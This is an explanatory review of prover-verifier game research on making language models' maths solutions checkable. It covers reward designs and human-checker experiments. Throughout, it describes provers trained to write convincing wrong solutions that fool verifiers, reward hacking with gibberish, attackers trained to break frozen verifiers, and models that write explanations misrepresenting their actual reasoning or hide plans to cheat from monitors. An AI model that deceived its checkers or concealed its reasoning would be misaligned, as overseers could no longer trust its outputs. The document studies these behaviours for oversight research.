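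Other researchers use a penalty that only centres the scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes one based on the square of the two scores' sum, which doesn't depend on the gap between them. It was used to combine several reward models, because taking the lowest or median of their scores is meaningless if each model has added its own constant. Di and colleagues use the same penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a simpler method, in which the researchers shift all the scores by one fixed amount after training so that a set of human-written answers averages zero. This fixes the overall level but can't remove a constant that differs from problem to problem.

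Even with the regulariser, the comparison loss does not ensure that a single cut-off separates right solutions from wrong ones, as the theory requires. A verifier could score every right solution above every wrong one for the same problem, yet score a wrong solution to an easy problem above a right solution to a hard one. Kirchner and colleagues chose comparisons because they were more convenient to implement. They report that the usual cross-entropy loss, which compares each solution with its own label, did not change the overall course of training in preliminary experiments. Kim and Lee used cross-entropy and kept a squared penalty, but their scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the penalty as printed pulls scores towards rejection instead of towards the middle.

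### Three ways to reward the prover

Anil and colleagues could adjust the numbers in a prover's message slightly to raise its score, but this doesn't work for text, because a language model picks discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Kirchner and colleagues therefore use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs only a reward for each finished solution. They also subtract a small penalty for drifting away from the initial model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the usual reason for this penalty, which is to limit how much a model can exploit the flaws of whatever scores it.

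They tried three rewards. The simplest is the verifier's score alone:

$$R_{\text{score}} = V(x,z)$$

Here the prover is not assigned a role, and right and wrong solutions get the same reward if they are equally convincing. This breaks the theorem's first condition, that a solution that does the job must always get more reward than one that doesn't. It meets the second, that among solutions that do the job, a higher score must bring more reward. This setup also encourages reward hacking. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained against a small maths verifier got undeserved rewards mostly by submitting single symbols or gibberish.

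Kirchner and colleagues deliberately let this happen. They call the method iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They train the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers are right. Then they collect solutions from every stage of the decline, half of them right and half wrong, and add them to the next verifier's training data. They still use the ground-truth labels, but only to correct the verifier.

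*Correctness-gated convincingness* brings the labels into the prover's reward. As before, let $q$ be 1 if the prover did the job its role required and 0 if it didn't:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} V(x,z) & \text{if } q = 1 \\ V_0 & \text{if } q = 0 \end{cases}$$

The constant $V_0$ must be lower than any score the verifier gives in practice, and the researchers set it to −2. The reward then meets both of the theorem's conditions.

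It does so only if $V_0$ is below every score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, as in the theory, and a prover that fails at its job gets exactly 0. A verifier that rejects everything then gives the helpful prover 0 whether it is right or wrong, so the prover has no incentive to be right. If the provers in both roles answer every problem incorrectly, the verifier makes no errors by rejecting all their answers. This is an equilibrium, because no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, but the helpful prover is useless. A penalty strictly below the lowest score rules this equilibrium out.

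The unknown constants in the verifier's scores can also affect the helpful prover's incentives. If all the scores for a problem were 3 points lower than usual, a correct solution that would normally get −0.5 would get −3.5, which is worse than the −2 the helpful prover gets for a wrong solution. The regulariser makes such shifts less likely.

Di and colleagues also give priority to wrongness when they train their model to write plausible mistakes. A wrong solution in the proper format gets a reward of 1, plus bonuses for plausibility and for the quality of its reasoning. A right one gets only the reasoning bonus, and anything badly formatted gets −1. They penalize bad formatting because the model's answer could otherwise be marked wrong just because the grader can't read it. A deceptive prover in the game might do this too, although its solution would still have to convince the verifier.

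### The reward that worked best

Kirchner and colleagues got the best results for legibility from their third reward, *signed relative convincingness*, which fits the theorem least neatly. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Subtracting the batch's average score from each score gives the relative score $V'$, and the reward is

$$R_{\text{signed}} = \begin{cases} V'(x,z) & \text{if } V'(x,z) > 0 \text{ and } q = 1 \\ -V'(x,z) & \text{if } V'(x,z) > 0 \text{ and } q = 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V'(x,z) \le 0 \end{cases}$$

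A solution that scores above average receives a reward equal to its score minus the average if it accomplishes the task. If it doesn't, the reward is the negative of that difference. Every other solution receives a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which are right, wrong, right and wrong, and the verifier scores them 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5. The average is 0.25, so the relative scores are 1.75, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.75. The first solution is right and gets a reward of 1.75. The second is also more convincing than average, but it is wrong, so it gets −0.75. The other two get −1 each.

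If the deceptive prover had written the same four solutions, the top two rewards would change sign. The convincing right answer would get −1.75 and the convincing wrong one 0.75, while the other two would still get −1. The table also shows the rewards these solutions would get under the other reward functions.

| Solution | Raw score | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, deceptive | Gated, helpful | Gated, deceptive | Score alone |
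|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.0 | 1.75 | −1.75 | 2.0 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Because the reward uses relative scores, adding a constant to every score for a problem does not change the reward. If every score in the table were 3 points lower, the signed relative rewards would be the same. A trick that makes all of a prover's solutions more convincing by the same amount also does not increase its reward, since the average score rises by that amount too.

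In the helpful prover's column, the reward meets both of the theorem's conditions among solutions that score above the average, but not across all solutions. A correct but unconvincing solution earns −1, less than the −0.75 for a wrong but fairly convincing one, which breaks the first condition. The second fails because all solutions below the average earn the same reward, so raising a score from −1.5 to −0.5 doesn't increase it.

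The odd ordering occurs only when the wrong solution is less than 1 point above the average. A wrong solution 1.5 points above it would receive −1.5, so the most persuasive errors are still penalized the most. The penalty also jumps at the average, from almost nothing for a wrong solution just above it to a full point for one just below.

Kirchner and colleagues know that the flat −1 departs from their theory, but they chose it to put convincingness ahead of doing the job and found that this helped training converge. They explain that under the gated reward, a deceptive prover can improve its reward at once by giving wrong answers, however clumsily it argues for them. It may then settle into a distinctive style, which the verifier can learn to recognise instead of learning to find errors. (The verifier in FindThePlus could have relied on a similar "tell".) Under the signed relative reward,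 an unconvincing wrong solution earns no more than an unconvincing right one. The deceptive prover gets a positive reward only when its wrong solution scores above the average of its batch, so it has to make its wrong solutions persuasive.

The drawback is that the helpful prover has a bad incentive on some problems. If the verifier gives low scores to the correct solutions in a batch because they are hard to follow, and slightly higher scores to wrong ones, training will push the prover towards the wrong ones. This can't happen when the batch also contains a correct solution that scores above the average, because that solution gets a higher reward than all the wrong ones. The flaw therefore matters most on hard problems, where the prover rarely finds a correct solution that a small model can follow and where people would most like help from a stronger model.

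The size of the flat penalty matters too. If the four scores in the example were all ten times smaller, the top two rewards for the helpful prover would shrink to 0.175 and −0.075, but the bottom two would still be −1. The reward would then depend heavily on being above average and very little on being right. Kim and Lee avoid this in their reproduction by dividing the relative scores by their standard deviation, which makes the top two rewards about 1.3 and −0.56 at either scale. This was the other change they made to speed up training.

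### When to stop

With the signed relative reward, Kirchner and colleagues end a round when the verifier scores the deceptive prover's wrong solutions as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. By then the deceptive prover is producing the kind of solution that the next verifier needs to be trained on. For the gated reward, they also require that fewer than 5% of the deceptive prover's answers be correct. Some of their other runs lasted a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps instead, and they saw no qualitative difference between the two ways of stopping.

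Kim and Lee use a similar rule in their variant, but with a running average of the scores so that a single lucky batch doesn't end the round. They also set a limit of eight passes through the training problems.

OpenAI describes the training as complete when the deceptive prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Kim and Lee reached this point and stopped training in the fourth round of their reproduction, when the deceptive prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores within the eight passes. As with any attack on a frozen verifier, such a failure may only mean that the prover was too weak or ran out of time.

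## What training did to the verifier, the provers and human checkers

Most of the evidence on how the game affects language models comes from experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, which used grade-school maths and GPT-4-family models that are now several generations old. Kim and Lee have since reproduced part of the training with small open models but did not test the results on people.

With the signed relative reward, which gave Kirchner and colleagues their main results, the provers in both roles became steadily more convincing to the frozen verifier within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose too, but it dipped towards the end of the round, probably because one set of weights plays both roles and by then the model has had a lot of practice at writing wrong solutions. Kim and Lee saw the same dip in their reproduction. From one round to the next, the helpful prover got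 more problems right, while the deceptive prover needed more steps to make its wrong solutions as convincing as the right ones. Kim and Lee's prover solved 9.6% of test problems before training and 22.3% after.

### How long the verifier holds out

If the deceptive prover needs more steps in later rounds, the verifier may have become harder to fool. But the shared weights could also be slowing the prover down. To find out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that only ever played the deceptive role, and set them against the verifiers from five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. They used three kinds of attacker, one for each reward:

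- The signed relative and correctness-gated attackers succeeded when 95% of their answers were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's right ones from the same round.
- The attacker rewarded by the verifier's score alone succeeded when fewer than 20% of its answers were right.

Attackers generally took longer to break verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to break. After round 0, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute. When it had a thousandth, the signed relative and score-only attackers could still break it until round 4.

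The first success test has a weakness. If the helpful prover's correct solutions score higher in later rounds, an attacker needs a higher score to match them, even if the verifier is no better at spotting errors. The score-only attack has no such target, so its slowdown is clearer evidence that the verifier became harder to fool. The larger verifiers also provide better evidence than the one a thousandth of the prover's size, because the researchers had tuned the training mixture for that one.

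A second test needs no attacker. The verifier scores $n$ solutions to a problem, half of them right and half wrong, and the researchers check whether the one with the highest score is right. With $n = 2$, this measures how often a right solution outscores a wrong one. Larger values of $n$ expose rarer failures. Suppose a verifier ranks everything correctly except that 1 wrong solution in 50 outscores every right one. It gets 98% of pairs right. But with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to choose from, the chance that none of the wrong ones is of that kind is

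$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so its top choice is wrong almost two times in three.

Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from each round's helpful prover and had the verifier from the same round choose among them. The choices got better in later rounds. Half the solutions were correct in every round, so the improvement can't come simply from the prover making fewer mistakes. It could still come partly from the prover if its correct and incorrect solutions had become easier to tell apart.

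### How weak the verifier can be

Training went much the same way for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but failed for those with the smallest and largest shares.

At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One of them attempted the problem about Shawna's father. It began with many sentences about introducing useful notations and naming conventions, then changed the ages to dollar amounts, miscalculated 3 × 5 as 190, and answered 385.

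When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were again hard to follow and the verifier did not get more robust from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings in either case, but they suspect more fundamental causes. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the solutions at all. One that closely resembles the prover may be easy to fool because the prover can predict its mistakes.

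The first explanation fits the results of a Salesforce study that involved no training. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On problems of medium difficulty, the better a model was at solving, the better it was at checking. This advantage levelled off on easy problems, and on hard ones there was a threshold. A stronger model's mistakes were also harder to catch than a weaker one's, even though the stronger model hadn't been trained to deceive. Making the prover more capable therefore makes the verifier's job harder in both of the prover's roles.

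Kim and Lee also had trouble with a small verifier. In a preliminary run of their variant of the game, a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters brought little visible improvement in legibility. Their main experiments used a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and a prover with 7 billion. These parameter counts don't map directly onto the compute ratios in the earlier experiments.

### Smaller flaws

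Early in training, the deceptive prover could convince the verifier with solutions that were wrong in almost every line. One solution from round 0 answers a problem about John, who takes three exams in three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, and the problem asks for the length of the third. The prover writes 45 + 90 = 110, then 3 × 60 = 150, then 150 − 110 = 33. All three calculations are wrong, but the verifier gave the solution a high score.

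A solution from round 3 is much better made. In the problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint and split the cost of the paint, which is $50 a gallon. Each gallon covers 400 square feet. The prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25, when the answer is 2.875. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that error, so the prover arrives at four gallons instead of three, and $100 each instead of $75.

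To see whether this was a general trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating of the deceptive prover's portions rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. Flaws appeared in fewer places, but GPT-4 could still find them, so a solution that fools the small verifier doesn't necessarily fool a stronger model.

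One exception to the trend is another high-scoring solution from late in round 3, in which the prover has to count the days from 1 November to 28 February. It counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and later divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. A person could probably reject this solution in under 45 seconds.

The deceptive solutions in Kim and Lee's variant of the game changed in a similar way. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the model has to find the total. Before training, its solution reaches the correct answer of 168 halfway through, then adds 42 again and ends with a claim that the verifier will be convinced. After eight rounds, its solution correctly gives 126 for the second day but stops without adding the first day's 42.

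### Forty-five seconds per solution

For the main human experiment, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors to judge solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The contractors also judged solutions from the initial model and from one trained only to get answers right. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every stage of training, so guessing would score 50%. To limit learning and fatigue, the researchers didn't tell contractors whether their judgements were correct and had them work for no more than four hours each. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

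Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, and they spent less time on the ones they judged correctly. Kirchner and colleagues show both trends in graphs without stating the percentages or times. By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the initial model, which solved far fewer problems.

If later rounds brought people's accuracy at checking solutions back up to its starting level, earlier rounds must have made the solutions harder to check. So there is no sign that the game taught the prover to write more clearly than it did at the start. Later rounds made its solutions easier to check again while it kept getting better at maths. This is still useful, because training for right answers alone raised the prover's accuracy further but left solutions that people struggled to judge.

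The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the label covers only the final answer, which affects how to read the result. A careful contractor who rejected a right answer reached by bad reasoning would presumably have been marked wrong.

In each round, the researchers showed people only problems with both a right and a wrong solution among 128 attempts, which excluded about a third of the problems. As the prover improves, it stops getting the easiest problems wrong, so those are the most likely to drop out. That would make the remaining problems harder and hold people's accuracy down, so it probably doesn't explain why their accuracy improved.

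The wrong solutions in this experiment were all honest mistakes by the helpful prover or one of the comparison models. Contractors judged the deceptive prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The pilot's ten contractors had a minute for each solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month.

In the pilot, people judged the deceptive prover's solutions fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds. The flaws may have become harder to see, or the contractors may have become tired or bored. Practice would raise accuracy and hide part of a real decline. The design can't separate these effects. Kirchner and colleagues still report this result in their abstract alongside the main experiment's result, without mentioning this limitation.

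| Solutions that people judged | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover, small verifier | Main, 75 people, 45 seconds | Accuracy rose over the rounds and correct judgements got faster |
| Deceptive prover, small verifier | Pilot, 10 people, 1 minute | Accuracy started fairly high and fell |
| Helpful prover, verifier of equal size | Pilot | Poor legibility |
| Prover rewarded by the verifier's score alone | Pilot | No significant change over three rounds |

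Even if the decline is real, it doesn't contradict the theory. The deceptive prover is supposed to get better at deceiving, and people, unlike the verifier, aren't retrained. Someone who relied on their own reading, without the verifier's score, would face a more skilled deceptive prover after every round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the subtle errors to train models that write critiques.

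### The other two rewards

The correctness-gated reward follows the theory most closely but worked less well. The deceptive prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but only slowly learned to make them convincing. The number of steps it needed to match the helpful prover fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5, so robustness did not improve steadily. The researchers attribute this to the telltale difference in style between the two roles, and add that they may not have tuned this version well or run it for enough rounds. They did not test it with humans.

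Rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone breaks one of the theorem's conditions, but it worked better than that might suggest. Kirchner and colleagues ran this version with verifiers from a ten-thousandth of the prover's size up to equal size. In later rounds, the prover could generally train for longer before its accuracy collapsed, although the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size had some setbacks. Verifiers between about a three-hundredth and a hundredth of the prover's size improved the most. The verifiers also got better at choosing the best of $n$ solutions. However, they improved only sometimes against attackers trained with the other two rewards, so part of what they had learned was specific to the attack they had trained on.

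People's accuracy on this prover's solutions showed no significant change over three rounds. This is the clearest hint that a verifier can become more robust without the prover's writing becoming easier for people to check. It is only a hint because the result comes from the ten-person pilot and from a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, which was not among the verifiers that gained most from this reward.

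By contrast, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for being convincing, and people got worse at judging answers in their reading task. People's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model trained for that task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose one. In the score-only version of the game, people's accuracy may have stayed flat instead of falling because the verifier is corrected with labels after every round, though the tasks and models differ too much to be sure. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* questions whether the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that ordinary training misleads people unintentionally.

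### From small models to people

For oversight, the most important claim is that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues write that this surprised them. Their main experiment supports the claim, since people became more accurate at checking the prover's solutions even though nobody trained it on human judgements.

A less interesting explanation is that a tougher verifier helps people by stopping the prover from exploiting it. A verifier that is easy to fool lets the prover drift into strange text that scores well but that people can't follow. Preventing this drift would help people whether or not the same things are difficult for a small model and a person. This explanation fits the result quite well, because legibility returned to its initial level but did not rise above it.

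It is unclear whether a verifier has to be weak for the prover to write clearly. Training with a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that people couldn't follow, as expected if the verifier must be weak. But that verifier also failed to become more robust, so the prover may have been exploiting it. A fair test would need a strong verifier that is also hard to fool.

Other experiments suggest that legibility carries over well from one small model to another. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. They ranked 12 strong models by how much their reasoning helped. Two different weak models produced nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.90), but the study did not include people.

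In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), nineteen undergraduates and three small models judged answers to 40 competition maths problems, half of them answered correctly. Given the full solutions, the students were right 80.9% of the time and the models 84.8%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

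Zhu and colleagues call this high agreement, but much of it comes from both groups usually being right. Two judges with those accuracies who made their mistakes independently, and who didn't lean towards accepting or rejecting, would agree on

$$0.848 \times 0.809 + 0.152 \times 0.191 \approx 0.715$$

of the solutions. With chance agreement at 0.5, that gives a kappa of about 0.43. The real figure is only slightly higher, so there is little sign that the students and the models were fooled by the same solutions. The sample is small, and nobody had trained the solutions to be checkable or deceptive.

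The students also did no worse when shown only the final answer. They judged 83.6% correctly, because they could often work the problem out themselves. The small models, answering without any reasoning of their own, judged 55.0% correctly, so a written solution matters much more to a judge who can't solve the problem.

This is a difficulty for any experiment on grade-school maths, since nearly every adult can do it with enough time. The 45-second limit keeps people from solving the problem themselves, but it is tight. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check solutions to problems from the same collection, GSM8K. Most of the solutions had a planted error. People who read plain step-by-step text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly and took 64.7 seconds on average, though they also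 had to say where the error was. Shorter or better organised solutions would help people who are short of time, but people who can't follow the argument might need an entirely different one. A prover that is far more capable than its readers will mostly have readers who can't follow its argument.

Layout alone can make a large difference to people. In the same experiment, a diagram of the steps raised accuracy to 85.6% and cut the time to 57.9 seconds, with no change to the underlying reasoning. Small models may not respond the same way. When Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite GSM8K solutions as numbered steps or in simpler language, small models became slightly worse at judging them. The two results don't conflict, since a text rewrite is not a diagram, but they suggest that a prover trained to satisfy a small model could miss changes that would help people a lot.

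All of the evidence from game-trained provers comes from a single collection of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested deception on much harder questions, the graduate-level science problems of GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for a wrong answer while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted it in 18 of 198, a difference that could be chance. That is a good result for a small verifier on hard questions, but Sonnet was only prompted, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' attackers found their exploits through reinforcement learning against the frozen verifier, sometimes after thousands of steps.

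## The loss of accuracy, and a separate model that explains

To see what the verifier contributes, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover without one. A program compared this prover's final answer with the label and rewarded a match, regardless of how the solution was written. The prover received the same small penalty as the others for drifting from the initial model.

This prover got more problems right than the one trained with the game, but its solutions became hard to read. They grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. That may well help accuracy, since a second method can expose a mistake in the first, but it gives the reader more to read. Later in training the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. By 8,000 steps they had reached the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

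The contractors from the main human experiment judged solutions that this prover wrote after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, again with 45 seconds for each. They were slower and less accurate than with the initial model's solutions, and according to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems that the prover couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

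### The legibility tax

Training with the game kept the solutions readable but reduced their accuracy. Kim and Lee put the game-trained prover at about 60% on the grade-school problems and the prover trained only for right answers at about 80%. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement of training for right answers alone, which would put the initial model at roughly 40%. The 20-point difference between the two provers is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct.

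The word "tax" comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), a blog post by one of Kirchner's co-authors. Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If a safer model has to write two solutions and keep the better one to match a competing model, it needs twice the computing power to run, so the tax is 100%. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might drive customers away in a competitive market. AI systems that do safety research don't have to compete for customers, so using ten or even a hundred times the computing power could be acceptable for them. Kirchner and colleagues report the legibility tax only as lost accuracy.

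They also think they may have overstated the loss of accuracy. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write clearly also affected how it solved the problem. They could have stopped the other prover's training earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. Some of the loss may also be unrelated to clear writing, since the game trained its prover's weights to produce wrong answers as well as right ones.

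Newer models also show a weak tension between accuracy and legibility. Among the 12 reasoning models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weak models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for usefulness and third for accuracy, so a model can do well at both.

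### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work. One model would reason however it liked to get the answer, and a second would turn that reasoning into a well-written proof. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea, which they call the decoupled prover-verifier game. It has three models:

- The *solver* trains only to get right answers. Its weights then stay fixed.
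- The *translator* reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution. In its faithful role it has to keep the solver's answer. In its deceptive role it argues for a wrong answer, with the true one in its prompt.
- The *verifier* reads the problem and the translator's text and estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

A fixed solver will get some problems wrong, and the translator isn't allowed to correct it. The original definition of completeness therefore can't apply, because it requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee replace it with a conditional. Write $t(x)$ for the faithful translator's text on problem $x$, with $c$ for correctness and $v$ for the verifier's score as before:

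$$\text{for every } x, \text{ if } c(x,t(x)) = 1 \text{ then } v(x,t(x)) = 1$$

The soundness requirement is unchanged. Suppose a solver gets 57 problems out of 100 right, and the verifier accepts the translations of those 57 solutions and rejects the other 43. This system fails the original definition but is checkable under the new one. It would be very useful in practice, because a user would know exactly which answers to rely on.

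The new definition is easier to satisfy, though. If the solver were always wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would be complete and sound. Checkability no longer indicates how accurate the answers are, so someone has to measure that separately.

Kim and Lee prove an equilibrium theorem like the original one, but with faithfulness to the solver in place of correctness. They count a translation as faithful whenever its final answer matches the solver's, even if its argument is completely different.

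### What the translator earns when the solver is wrong

When the solver gets a problem wrong, the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer. The theorem still gives it a higher reward for being more convincing, and Kim and Lee note in their proof that both roles are then trying to trick the verifier. This does no harm at an exact equilibrium, because the verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0. Real verifiers make mistakes, and Kim and Lee used a different reward for training.

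The translator writes four solutions to a problem in one role. Let $v'$ be a solution's score after subtracting the average of the four and dividing by their standard deviation. Let $q$ be 1 if the solution does its job, which means keeping the solver's answer in the faithful role and giving a wrong answer in the deceptive one. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if } q = 0 \text{ or } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if } q = 1,\ v' > 0, \text{ and the role is deceptive or the solver is right} \\ -v' & \text{if } q = 1,\ v' > 0, \text{ the role is faithful and the solver is wrong} \end{cases}$$

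Kim and Lee adapted this from the signed relative reward of the original game. There the flat penalty was 1 point and applied only to solutions that scored no better than average, so a convincing solution that failed at its job lost its relative score instead. Here every solution that fails at its job loses 2 points. The last case, for a wrong solver, is new. Take four solutions that all do their job, with the verifier scores from the earlier example (2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5):

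| Standardised score | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.30 | −1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| −0.56 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.30 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator can't earn a positive reward. It loses 2 points if it changes the answer, even to the right one, and if it defends the wrong answer, it loses more the more persuasive its defence is.

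But an unpersuasive defence gets the largest penalty, a flat 2 points. An above-average solution always loses less, because a standardised score among four solutions can't be higher than about 1.73. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three. In the wrong-solver column, the top solution's −1.30 is slightly above the others' average of −1.52, so training makes that solution slightly more likely. The second solution's −0.56 is well above the others' average of −1.77, so it gets a much larger push. With the changed sign, the translator's most convincing defence of a wrong answer no longer earns the highest reward, but the translator still learns to sound more convincing than average.

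The translator would be safer if it exposed the solver's mistake, for example by writing out the faulty step so plainly that the verifier rejects it, but the reward doesn't encourage this. The faithful translator also gets no indication of whether the solver is right, so it can treat correct and incorrect solutions differently only if it detects the error itself.

### Did the tax go away?

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, as both solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. They trained on 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K, and tested on 1,024 others. The base model solved 9.6% of the test problems, and the trained solver solved 57.0%. After eight rounds of the decoupled game, the translator answered 56.9% correctly, compared with only 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game.

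On a test of this size, the gap between 57.0% and 56.9% is one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers.

That accuracy is unsurprising, because the faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator could score just as well by writing nonsense and then copying the answer. To show that the tax has gone, Kim and Lee would also have to show that the translations are easy to check, and they offer much less evidence for that. The deceptive translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also observe that the faithful translations generally got shorter and better structured, but they acknowledge that they didn't test them on people.

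The loss of accuracy could also have moved from the solver to the verifier. If the verifier can't follow a translation, it will reject a correct answer, and a user who relies on the verifier loses that answer just as if the solver had got it wrong. Kim and Lee report how many of the final answers were correct, but not how many of the correct ones the verifier accepted.

Kim and Lee's own example isn't reassuring. It is only one example, but it shows how a translator that already has the answer can leave out the step that justifies it. In the library problem, the model has to add yesterday's 42 books to today's 126. Before training, the faithful translation is wordy but includes every step, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. The faithful translation from round 8 works out 126 for today and then gives 168 as the answer, without the addition. The deceptive translation from the same round stops at 126.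 The two round 8 translations contain the same calculation, and a reader who only checks whether the last line follows from the one before would prefer the wrong one. Kim and Lee present the shorter faithful version as an improvement because it gets straight to the point.

The same example suggests that this experiment may not have needed a translator, because the trained solver's own solution to the library problem is readable and includes the addition. Kirchner and colleagues proposed translation for reasoning that nobody could follow, so a fair test would start from solutions like those their own prover wrote after 7,000 steps.

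The ordinary game is also a weak baseline here. It kept 27% of the solver's improvement over the base model, against about half in the original experiment. Kim and Lee stopped it in the fourth round, while the decoupled game ran for eight. The most important difference, which they acknowledge, is that the ordinary prover could not reason before it began its proof, while the translator starts with a finished solution. The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% might therefore come from having two models, or just from being able to think before explaining. Testing a single model that reasons first, with the verifier reading only the proof it writes afterwards, would help to distinguish these explanations.

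Research outside the game also offers some support for the split. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on several kinds of written reasoning. Training on long reasoning from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, gave the best performance, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable, at 3.39 out of 5, and gave it 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports the same pattern across four models and recommends producing explanations for users separately. However, people's ratings of a text don't show whether they can find the errors in it.

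### When the explanation isn't the reasoning

In the decoupled game, the verifier never reads the reasoning that produced the answer. The translator's prompt tells it to follow the solver's reasoning exactly, but the reward depends only on the final answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes how even a single model can misrepresent its own reasoning, by guessing an answer in its private reasoning and then writing an explanation that makes the answer look carefully derived.

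This matters little for a maths problem, because a valid proof is valid even if the solver guessed the answer. It matters more when a reader can't settle the question from the text alone. Someone reading a model's business plan can't check every claim in it, and would want to know if the model had chosen the plan for a reason that the explanation leaves out.

The main argument for accepting this loss is that reasoning may be more honest if nobody trains it to look good. Kirchner and colleagues worried that training a model to reason legibly could teach it to hide its intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning might reveal more without such training. Training usually rewards a reasoning model only for its final output, so its reasoning can contain things that would be penalised in the output, such as a plan to cheat.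 The model may also have to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, because it can't do enough steps in a row internally.

Korbak and colleagues warn that when the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, training the output to score well with a judge can change the reasoning too, which is a reason to use two models instead of one. In Kim and Lee's design, the solver's weights are fixed before the translator starts training, so the verifier's scores can't affect the solver's reasoning. A second monitor could then check that reasoning for signs of bad intent, while the verifier checks the translation for errors.

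There is good evidence that a model's reasoning would give such a monitor useful information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests across 24 environments, in which monitors that read a model's reasoning almost always did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. When OpenAI asked the models follow-up questions about what they had done, the reasoning behind their replies revealed more than the replies themselves.

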